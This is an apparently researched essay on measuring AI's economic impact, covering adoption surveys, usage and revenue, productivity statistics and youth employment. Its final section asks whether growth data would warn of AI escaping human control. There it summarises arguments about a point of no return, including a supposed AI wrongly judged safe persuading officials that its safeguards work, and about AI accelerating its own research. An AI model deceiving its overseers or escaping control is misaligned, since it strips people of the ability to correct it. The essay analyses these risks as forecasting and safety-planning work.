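Firms' forecasts of their own AI use give about six months' extra warning. Early forecasts were too optimistic: in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, TechInformed reported from a BEA working paper. About 18% already used AI when they made that forecast, so they had only a small change to predict. They might do much worse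 at predicting a sudden jump.

The best survey of workers is by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who question a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* This is higher than the share of firms that use AI, partly because big employers are more likely to use it and partly because some workers use it without permission. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* cites a news report that nearly half of US employees use AI tools their employers have banned.

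Adoption rates count an accountant who asks a chatbot one question a week the same as one who gives it half her work. They may level off just as AI begins to matter most, because a firm or worker can adopt AI only once but can keep increasing its use. The share of work hours in which people use AI avoids this problem. It rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the period covered by the adoption rate. Workers in the survey also see the ten most important tasks in their occupation and report which ones AI helps with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* uses the answers of nearly 14,000 workers to measure adoption task by task. This could show use spreading from drafting emails to the central work of a profession.

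### Usage records and revenue

AI companies can see how people use AI from their own records, without surveying them. The most detailed published series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the company's model, Claude, by occupational task. It also separates automation, where Claude does the task for the user, from uses that help a person do it. Anthropic published releases in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026, so the latest figures can be several months old. The index covers only one company's customers, and it reports shares of use, which would stay the same if people used Claude ten times as much for every task.

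Revenue shows growth in total use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported on November 2 that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Most of that revenue came from customers who pay by the amount of text and other data the models process, so it tracks use more closely than subscription fees would. Growth slowed during the quarter and the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

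Customers' payments are better evidence than their opinions, but the sums are still small relative to the economy. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, or 0.2% of US GDP, and some of its customers are abroad. Even if all of them were American and every dollar they paid saved them three dollars of other costs, the net saving would be about 0.4% of GDP. Another twelvefold rise would take revenue to more than $800 billion, or 2.5% of GDP, and at the same growth rate that could happen in little more than a year.

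When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than use. If the price of processing a page halves while customers process four times as many pages, revenue only doubles. Revenue can also overstate the benefits, because firms pay for trials they later abandon. Policymakers would learn more by tracking prices, quantities and the share of customers who renew alongside revenue.

### From saved time to output

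Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask people who used AI how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* carries the results, which it last updated on August 4, 35 days after the second quarter ended. Workers reported saving 2.2% of all work hours. To estimate what this adds to output:

1. Workers used AI in 6.3% of their hours.
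2. Each of those hours saved about 0.35 hours, since 2.2 ÷ 6.3 = 0.35.
3. Labor is only one of the things a firm needs, so the saving is multiplied by labor's share of costs. The labor share of income in nonfarm business, 52.8%, is a rough substitute.
4. The gain in output is 0.063 × 0.35 × 0.528 = 1.2%.

The last multiplication assumes that firms keep the same equipment and buildings. Once they added enough of both to match their more effective workers, the gain would approach the full 2.2%. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated a gain of 1.1% when reported savings were lower, so the estimate here is fairly cautious.

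The 1.2% is the total gain since workers began using generative AI, but growth depends on how fast that total rises. Reported savings rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours in about a year and a half, or 0.4 points a year. Multiplying that by 0.528 gives a contribution of about 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth. For AI to contribute a full point, the share of hours saved would have to rise by about 1.9 points every year, which is almost five times the recent pace and close to the 2.2% reported in total so far.

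Even this small gain may not reach the statistics, because saved time becomes output only if someone uses it to produce more. Suppose an insurer settles 40 claims a day, with ten inspectors who each visit four damaged houses and ten clerks who each write up four claims. AI then halves the time it takes to write up a claim.

| What the insurer does | Workers | Claims settled per day | Claims per worker |
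|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the clerks keep the spare time | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Lays off five clerks | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Retrains three clerks as inspectors | 20 | 52 | 2.6 |

The clerks save the same time per claim in all three cases. In the first, productivity doesn't change, because the inspectors can't visit more houses. In the second, productivity rises by a third, but total output rises only if the five clerks find other work. The third case requires retraining and enough customers with damaged houses. Most of the delay between saved time and higher output is the time firms take to reorganize in this way, as it was with electric motors.

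Reported savings can also be wrong. People are guessing how long a task would have taken, and they may not count the time a colleague spends correcting the result or reading a report that AI made twice as long. A more serious problem is that the survey understates savings by covering only employed people, so it misses work that AI does with nobody present. If a company replaces its whole call center with AI, none of its former staff are there to report any hours saved. The measure would therefore be least reliable in a transformation that replaced workers outright, when AI companies' revenue would probably rise fastest.

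Some evidence suggests that part of the saved time becomes output. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that industries with more AI use have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. They don't claim that AI was the cause, and industries such as software may have both adopted AI sooner and been growing faster anyway. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*, firms in its district report that AI is helping them produce more with the staff they have, with few job cuts so far, which is similar to the third case in the table.

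### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms use AI's productivity gains to employ fewer people, hiring should weaken first in the jobs AI does best. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look for this in records from the payroll company ADP. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, divide them into five groups, and compare each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

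Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen about 11% since 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than it would be had it kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks.

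The shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. The study's earlier versions reported headline declines of 13% and then 16%, but those came from regressions that adjusted for what was happening at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the payroll figures every month.

Several findings count against reading the whole shortfall as an effect of AI:

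- Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their relative employment has fallen about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and the first 13 points only reversed the pandemic boom.
- Occupations that AI can help with also employ more graduates. The gap between the most and least exposed groups is 18 points, but it falls to 9 once the comparison allows for education, and is then only weakly significant. That adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
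- Lambert and Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found in online profiles and job advertisements that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found an effect of AI exposure.
- Bick and colleagues found no clear evidence that industries using more AI have changed their employment.

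Rising interest rates are a weaker explanation. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves a gap of 18 points, although that measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The table compares the most and least exposed groups of young workers between 2022 and 2024.

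| Difference in employment growth | ADP payrolls | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

Across all industries, the government figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its 2024 data may explain some of the difference, and ADP's sample leans toward large firms. The close match in professional, information and financial services is the most convincing part of the comparison, because office workers in these industries use AI most. Hiring of young people has fallen there, and AI is a plausible cause. But young people who can't get jobs at banks may be finding them in hospitals and schools, which would leave total employment unchanged.

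Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the effect on total output would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19% shortfall among young workers in those groups is little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample. If AI did all the missing workers' work, it would have saved about 0.3% of labor a year, close to the savings workers report in the surveys. The payroll data are more useful as an early warning, since a gap that spread to workers in their thirties and forties would affect far more of the economy. They could also give a false alarm if firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

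### Pay and prices

Pay has moved much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or AI exposure, and new hires in exposed jobs start on about the same pay as others. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed occupations. Employers also rarely cut salaries, but they can reduce hiring much sooner.

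The prices of services would probably move last. If labor is 60% of the cost of preparing a tax return and AI saves 10% of that labor, the cost falls 6%. Competing tax preparers would then have to cut their prices, or raise them 6% less than other businesses do. The government publishes consumer prices monthly, so a widening gap between the prices of services AI can do and those it can't would be visible fairly soon. This gap would be good evidence that the savings were real, because customers would be paying less. But it could stay small if firms kept the savings as profit or spent them on better service.

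## What do the indicators say together about AI so far?

Every measure so far has a weakness. For example, AI use rose for years with no visible effect on output, and profits grew partly because of oil. Several weak measures could still provide good evidence together if they tend to be wrong for different reasons. The economist William Nordhaus drew up a list of such measures before ChatGPT existed, and researchers at Stanford now update a version of it.

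### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked whether better computers and AI could make growth speed up without limit. His 2017 draft defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, fast enough to double output in less than four years.

In his model, the answer depends on how easily firms can replace labor with computing. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If firms respond by using more than twice as much computing per worker, computing's share of their costs rises, and the economy relies more and more on the input that improves fastest. Computers also help make more computers, so growth accelerates. If firms use less than twice as much, computing's share of costs shrinks. Labor, which grows slowly, then limits growth however cheap computing gets.

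Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers and capital that becomes 10% more effective each year. He assumed capital could replace labor slightly more easily than at the break-even point (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, where 1 is break-even). Growth exploded after about 70 years, and it passed 20% a year around when capital's share of income passed 80%.

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods with fast productivity growth, using 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. They were shifting slightly away from them, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The other six tests concern production:

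| Test | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labor with capital | Ambiguous | Estimates of the elasticity are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
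| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Strong growth in intellectual property, but a recent fall for computers |
| Statistics are missing large productivity gains | Negative | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology |

Nordhaus calculated that if the two positive trends continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

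Extending a trend in a straight line is a poor way to predict when an acceleration will happen. In the second quarter of 2026, the labor share in nonfarm business was 52.8%, which leaves 47.2% for capital. At Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in 70 years. At the latest year's pace of about 1.9 points, it would take 17 years. The shorter estimate is not very reliable, because higher energy prices probably raised profits that year, but the gap shows how much the predicted date depends on which years are used.

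### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 indicators. The tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity test because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of it. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. The ratio might rise at first if data centers multiply before they raise output much, but it should fall if machines later drive growth and each unit of capital produces more. The lab left out unmeasured productivity gains for now because nobody regularly estimates what the accounts omit, but it plans to add a measure from its own GDP-B project.

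Its additions include the ten-year real interest rate and growth in output, labor productivity, energy use and electricity generation. Two more measure how much of a product's price ultimately goes to owners of capital. Suppose a phone costs $100. The assembler pays $20 to workers, keeps $20 as a return on its capital and spends $60 on parts. The parts maker pays $15 to workers and keeps $45 as a return on its capital. Capital's share across the whole supply chain is $65, or 65%. A share of 100% would mean that machines make both the product and the machines that produce it, with no paid labor.

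To judge whether an indicator is unusually high, the lab compares it with simulations:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the indicator's history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for the tendency of high readings to follow one another. The lab first converts shares to ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), so that no simulated share can exceed 100%.
2. It uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history, and fits a new trend to that. This accounts for the chance that the original trend was partly luck.
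3. It simulates the years after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and stayed at that level.
4. It repeats this many times and compares the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulated averages.

An indicator at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation. One between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. These were the readings on July 1, 2026:

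| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy use; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any sector |
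| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation in these readings.

### Old trends and lucky draws

Both strong readings come from series that the lab's notes describe as continuing their historical upward trends. They score highly because the simulations hold the trend at its 2010 level. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 percentage points every year, and its swings around that trend have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level, or more than three standard deviations, so it counts as strong evidence even though it is still rising at the same rate. If the lab had extended the trend to 2026, the same share would be neutral.

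The lab made this choice deliberately, to count persistent trends as evidence. A trend that began long before generative AI is weak evidence about AI, but there is a case for the choice. Nordhaus asked only whether capital's share was rising, and a share that keeps rising gets closer to 100%. Recent pay data, however, fit his model badly. In the model, wages rise quickly even as labor's share of income shrinks, because each worker has more and better capital. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, US hourly pay fell about 1.3% after adjusting for business prices.

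The same choice probably makes the productivity tests harder to pass. Productivity grew quickly around 2000 and slowly in the 2010s, so a line fitted to its growth rate from 1997 to 2019 slopes down. The line is higher in 2010 than it would be if extended to 2026, so productivity growth has to recover further before it counts as evidence.

The other weakness is that, with this many indicators, one may look unusual by chance. If nothing has changed, each indicator has a 5% chance of passing the 95th percentile. With 12 independent indicators, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, and the chance that at least two do is 12%. The chance that at least six reach the 80th percentile, as six did in July, is only 2%.

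That 2% is weaker evidence than it looks because the indicators overlap. Output is part of both output growth and labor productivity growth, and software is part of two of the asset measures, so one chance fluctuation can raise several indicators at once. The old trends also explain the two strong readings better than luck does. Of the other ten indicators, four reached the 80th percentile. If those ten were independent, at least four would do so by luck about 12% of the time.

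The problem grows as the lab keeps updating the tracker. The tracker uses one-year averages, so it produces roughly one new set of readings each year. Over five years, 12 independent indicators would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one false strong reading. To keep that chance at 5% in any single year, the lab would have to raise its cut-off from the 95th percentile to the 99.6th, but it would then take longer to detect a real change.

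The tracker would be more useful if policymakers decided in advance which indicators matter most. Monopoly or an oil boom can raise capital's share of income, but transformative growth has to raise output, and AI that did people's work would raise output per hour too. The indicators for output and output per hour were both neutral in July.

### The dispute over productivity since 2022

Productivity looks stronger now than it did in July. On December 8, the government raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, above the 4.5% economists had expected, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Unit labor costs fell at a 2.0% rate. Productivity grew 2.4% over the year, and about half of that growth came in the third quarter. First-quarter growth was only 0.3%, according to a June estimate reported by Quartz (2026).

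IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software made up much of the upward revision to investment in GDP, mainly because the Bureau of Economic Analysis had revised the producer prices it uses to adjust software spending for inflation. A lower estimate of software prices raises real investment even if spending itself doesn't change. The new figure may well be more accurate, but a surprising quarter can still depend on a price index.

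Economists broadly agree that measured productivity has grown faster since 2022. They disagree about why, and about whether it will last.

Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, estimates that productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. In his August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, he calculates that a decade at the faster rate would make GDP per person 7% higher than a decade at the slower one. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also reported 2.2% growth for the whole business cycle, which began at the end of 2019. That longer period avoids starting in mid-2022, when productivity had just fallen back from its pandemic peak, which could exaggerate later growth. The bureau's previous figure was 2.0%, and part of the increase came from lower estimates of hours worked in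 2024 and 2025, while its estimates of output did not change.

Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, since AI investment was still small in 2022. Business formation and job switching had risen during the pandemic, which fits the timing better. AI could still be contributing now, so he compared the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms that used AI, weighted by employment. Sectors with more AI use had larger gains, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

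Retail weakens the relationship between AI use and productivity acceleration the most, because its productivity accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that he is on "thin statistical ice" here, and almost any weak relationship looks stronger once a researcher removes the observation that fits worst.

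The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, uses a model that assigns probabilities to high and low growth regimes, much as Kahn and Rich did. At the end of 2025, the model put the probability of high growth at 57% using labor productivity but only 21% using total factor productivity. Abdelrahman and Foerster interpret the gap as a sign that workers have better tools but the economy as a whole has not become much more efficient.

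They found a similar gap in the 1990s, with labor productivity starting to pull ahead of total factor productivity around mid-1996. When they reran the model with data ending in 1997, both probabilities were rising and labor productivity gave the more optimistic reading, but neither was conclusive. This similarity makes them cautiously optimistic about AI, but it is weak evidence because a surge that later faded could also start with mixed signals. They did not rerun the model for the early 1980s, when a surge did fade.

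The bank's later assessment was a little more positive about productivity. In September, Li (2026) wrote in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* that faster labor productivity growth was driving the expansion. But GDP had grown only 2.1% over four quarters, in line with the bank's estimate of the trend, and faster productivity growth was making up for slow growth in hours worked.

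CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck, bases its argument on those hours. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–19 to 2.4% since 2022. Over roughly the same period, growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 points a year, while output growth hardly changed. In the 1995–2000 boom, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from its usual 3%. Luck thinks today's pattern looks more like 2009, when hours fell faster than output. He thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink.

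His best evidence comes from comparing industries. Industries that had kept the most surplus labor by 2021 had the largest slowdown in hours worked afterward. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries would cut back on labor or where productivity would accelerate through 2024.

Luck's national figures are less persuasive. If the supply of workers stops growing and nothing else changes, output growth should fall. If output growth stays the same, firms are producing more per hour, as they would if technology had really improved. Luck writes that hours worked are falling, but the official figures for early 2026 show them rising slowly, at annual rates of 0.7% in the first quarter and 0.3% in the second.

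The surplus would also have to be large. An extra 1.1 points of productivity growth a year for four years adds up to more than 4%, so firms would have started with at least 4% more labor than they needed. That is possible, because firms misjudged their staffing by a similar amount in 2009, but the explanation gets harder to believe with each year the gains continue.

Slow growth in hours also complicates the San Francisco Fed's reading. Suppose firms used to add 3% a year to their capital and 1.3% to hours, so that capital per hour grew 1.7%. If they now add 2.5% to capital and nothing to hours, capital per hour grows 2.5%, even though they are adding capital more slowly. With a capital share of 40%, the faster growth in capital per hour raises labor productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Luck finds that capital growth slowed, so equipment per worker may have risen mainly because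 firms have hired fewer workers.

The two sides disagree about total factor productivity. Syverson says it shows the same acceleration as labor productivity. Luck cites the San Francisco Fed's version, which removes the effect of firms using their staff and machines more intensively, and which grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Both could be right if that intensity has risen. But the adjustment is an estimate, and Kurmann and Sims found that later versions of such a series can differ a lot, so one year of near-zero growth is weak evidence.

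AI's direct contribution to productivity growth is probably positive but small. Workers' reported time savings imply that AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year. That would be between a fifth and a third of the acceleration, depending on whether one uses Luck's figure of 1.1 points or Syverson's 0.7.

### Data that would separate the explanations

More quarterly productivity figures will help only slowly. By the simple test for a new trend, a rise of 0.7 points takes 19 quarters to detect if quarterly noise is 1.5 points, and 74 quarters if it is 3 points. The third quarter of 2026 was the 17th since mid-2022. Even a clear result would not identify the cause, so other data matter more:

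| What to watch | If firms are shedding surplus labor | If AI is raising productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring when output grows | Picks up once the surplus is gone | Stays low |
| Productivity growth | Falls back toward 1.5% or less | Stays high or rises |
| Industries with the largest gains | Those that kept too many workers in 2021 | Those that use AI most |
| Adjusted total factor productivity | Stays weak | Rises, perhaps after a delay |

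Hiring is the quickest of these to observe, and Greenspan proposed the same test in 1992. So far it points to a lasting gain. Employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 while GDP grew at a 4.3% rate, and they cut jobs in November. But a shortage of workers would also keep hiring low. Pay can help distinguish the two explanations, because employers should bid up wages if they can't find workers but have no reason to if they need fewer.

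Industry data for 2025 and 2026 would be the best test of AI's role. Luck's industry productivity figures end in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI, so his results can rule out a large early effect but not a recent one. Researchers could repeat his comparison with both surplus labor and AI use in the same regression. Gains caused by surplus labor should fade first in the industries that had the most of it, while gains caused by AI should widen the gap between heavy and light users as use grows.

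Records from individual firms could show whether reported gains are real. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, who perceived larger productivity gains from AI than could be measured from data such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributes the gap to delays before output rises. Following the same firms for another year or two would test that explanation. Revenue per worker should rise at the firms that reported the largest gains if the delays are real, but not if the executives were too optimistic.

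## Would economic signals come in time for AI safety?

In the autumn of 2026, US output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, a good but ordinary figure. Meanwhile, outside investigators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. People who plan for AI safety care more about the pace of AI development, because they need to know when AI might escape human control or speed up its own development faster than anyone can respond. Either could happen before economic growth rises.

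### Growth and the point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against relying on growth figures because what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to be a period rather than a single day. It could come when a company finishes training or deploys a dangerous system, long before the system does any visible harm.

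Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. Each requires certain abilities, and each follows those abilities after some delay. Growth gives a warning only if the abilities behind it arrive earlier or take effect sooner. Kokotajlo sees no good reason to count on that, and several reasons why growth might come later:

- Raising output takes years. Companies have to design products and robots, build factories and compete with established firms. An AI system that developers had wrongly judged safe might only need to persuade officials that its safeguards worked and its critics were paranoid.
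- The first very capable systems may be expensive. A system that costs $1 million a day could be worth the money to a political faction, but it couldn't profitably replace office workers. Its yearly cost of $365 million is about 0.001% of US GDP.
- Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.
- Causing a catastrophe may be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors can already do the former, and none can do the latter.

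Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying on this analogy, which shows little more than that a transfer of power can come before faster growth.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can seize control, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth would speed up noticeably only once AI did perhaps 30% of the tasks people do now, and that AI this capable might also be able to cause a point of no return. If AI did 30% of all work at no cost and people moved to the other 70%, output would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. Spread over five years, that is an extra 7.4% a year, which would be easy to notice. But firms would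 take time to put the AI to work, so it would have these abilities before the extra growth appeared.

I think his argument shows that we can't be sure faster growth would come before a loss of control of AI, and he claims no more than that. Ordinary growth is still mildly reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing control within two years, that growth would speed up first in half of those cases, and that it would stay ordinary in all other cases. Seeing ordinary growth would then lower the chance to 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%, which is still too high for a safety planner to relax.

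### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, defined a slow AI "takeoff" in terms of economic growth. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output grows by an average of 19% a year if it doubles in four years, and by 100% if it doubles in one.

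Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers would build very useful AI some years before they built anything more powerful. If he is right, policymakers would get some warning from growth data, but less than four years. For example, world output could double over four years by growing 3%, 8%, 20% and then 50%, and then double again in the fifth year. The first year would look normal, so policymakers who needed a year of unusual data before they believed it would be convinced at the end of the second year at the earliest, two years before the one-year doubling began.

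Economic growth could also rise suddenly even if AI improved steadily. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows 2%, total growth is 2.9% in the first year, 10.7% in the second and 81% in the third. If the AI part only triples each year, total growth doesn't pass 10% until the fifth year. In both cases the AI part grows at a constant rate, but at first it is too small to affect total growth much.

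Regulation could keep growth low for even longer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Very powerful AI could then exist for years without making everybody rich.

### Bottlenecks in the economy and in research

Economists who doubt that AI will transform the economy suddenly often point to bottlenecks. If AI does part of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up is:

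speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that AI can't do

AI that does half the work doubles the pace, while AI that does 90% multiplies it by 10 and AI that does 99% by 100. Most of the gain therefore comes when the last bottlenecks disappear.

Bottlenecks could make economic signals more or less useful for safety, depending on where they are. If AI research itself is held back, for example by a shortage of computing power for experiments, models will improve gradually. Firms will have time to put each generation to work, and growth will rise visibly before AI can do everything. But if the bottlenecks are mostly in the wider economy, AI companies could go through several generations of models while other firms are still adopting the first.

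Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give some reasons to expect the economy to lag. They list slow human decisions and physical limits such as energy, the electric grid and cooling, though they think enough investment can overcome some of the physical limits. Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, and growth can't explode while people remain in charge of the important ones. In their account, people would have given up much of their control before growth exploded.

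They add that the usual model, in which AI gradually replaces human tasks, fails when AI also does research, because better AI then helps produce better AI. After full automation, they expect growth to rise toward the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year. At that rate, output would double within four years. Doubling in a single year would take 100% growth, so even a complete takeover of human work need not cause it.

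Ordinary jobs also demand skills that current models lack. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that models are less productive because they don't learn well from experience. He still expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, by 2030. If he is right about both, the economy could look fairly normal until quite late.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) divides the research feedback loop into three links: how much research labor better models supply, how much total research effort rises when labor increases but computing power doesn't, and how much progress the extra effort produces. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models recently brought a large increase in research labor. His view of computing power changed less. He argues that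 a twofold speed-up rules out the most severe bottlenecks some economists have proposed, but shortages of computing power could still slow progress later.

The formula above shows why. If AI has already made research 1.7 times as fast, the part it can't speed up takes at most 1 ÷ 1.7 = 59% of the time research used to take. If that part is 59%, AI research is already almost as fast as it can get, but if it is 5%, AI research could become 20 times as fast as it was before AI.

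### A speed-up inside one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the 11-week investigation at Anthropic that produced the twofold figure, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes it. The investigators reviewed computing power, staffing, employee surveys and performance data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

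National accounts would barely show it if AI made AI researchers much more productive. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 researchers and engineers at $1 million each, which comes to $20 billion, or 0.06% of US GDP. If AI doubled their productivity, the extra work would add another 0.06%. Statisticians would probably miss even that gain, because they value a company's in-house research at what it costs.

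The estimate is uncertain, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the investigators analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the investigators weighed it.

Anthropic's own threshold for this danger is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible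 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The investigation was also the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, moved its forecasts earlier in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4%.

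They then forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table gives some of their results.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
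| Keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All six forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The agreement between their methods is weaker evidence because several use data from the same company. The February date comes from a model that had just failed badly, and the forecasters could not establish why.

Small errors in the estimated speed-up also make a large difference to the forecast. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) proposed tracking how much AI speeds up programmers by subtracting 1 from the speed-up and measuring how fast the remainder doubles. The 1 is subtracted because a speed-up of 1 means AI is no help. To apply this method to the pace of research, suppose AI made research 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November, compared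 with research without AI. The excess over 1 rose from 0.2 to 0.7, and if it keeps growing at the same exponential rate, research will be 9.6 times as fast a year later. If the May figure was really 1.4, the method gives 3.1 times.

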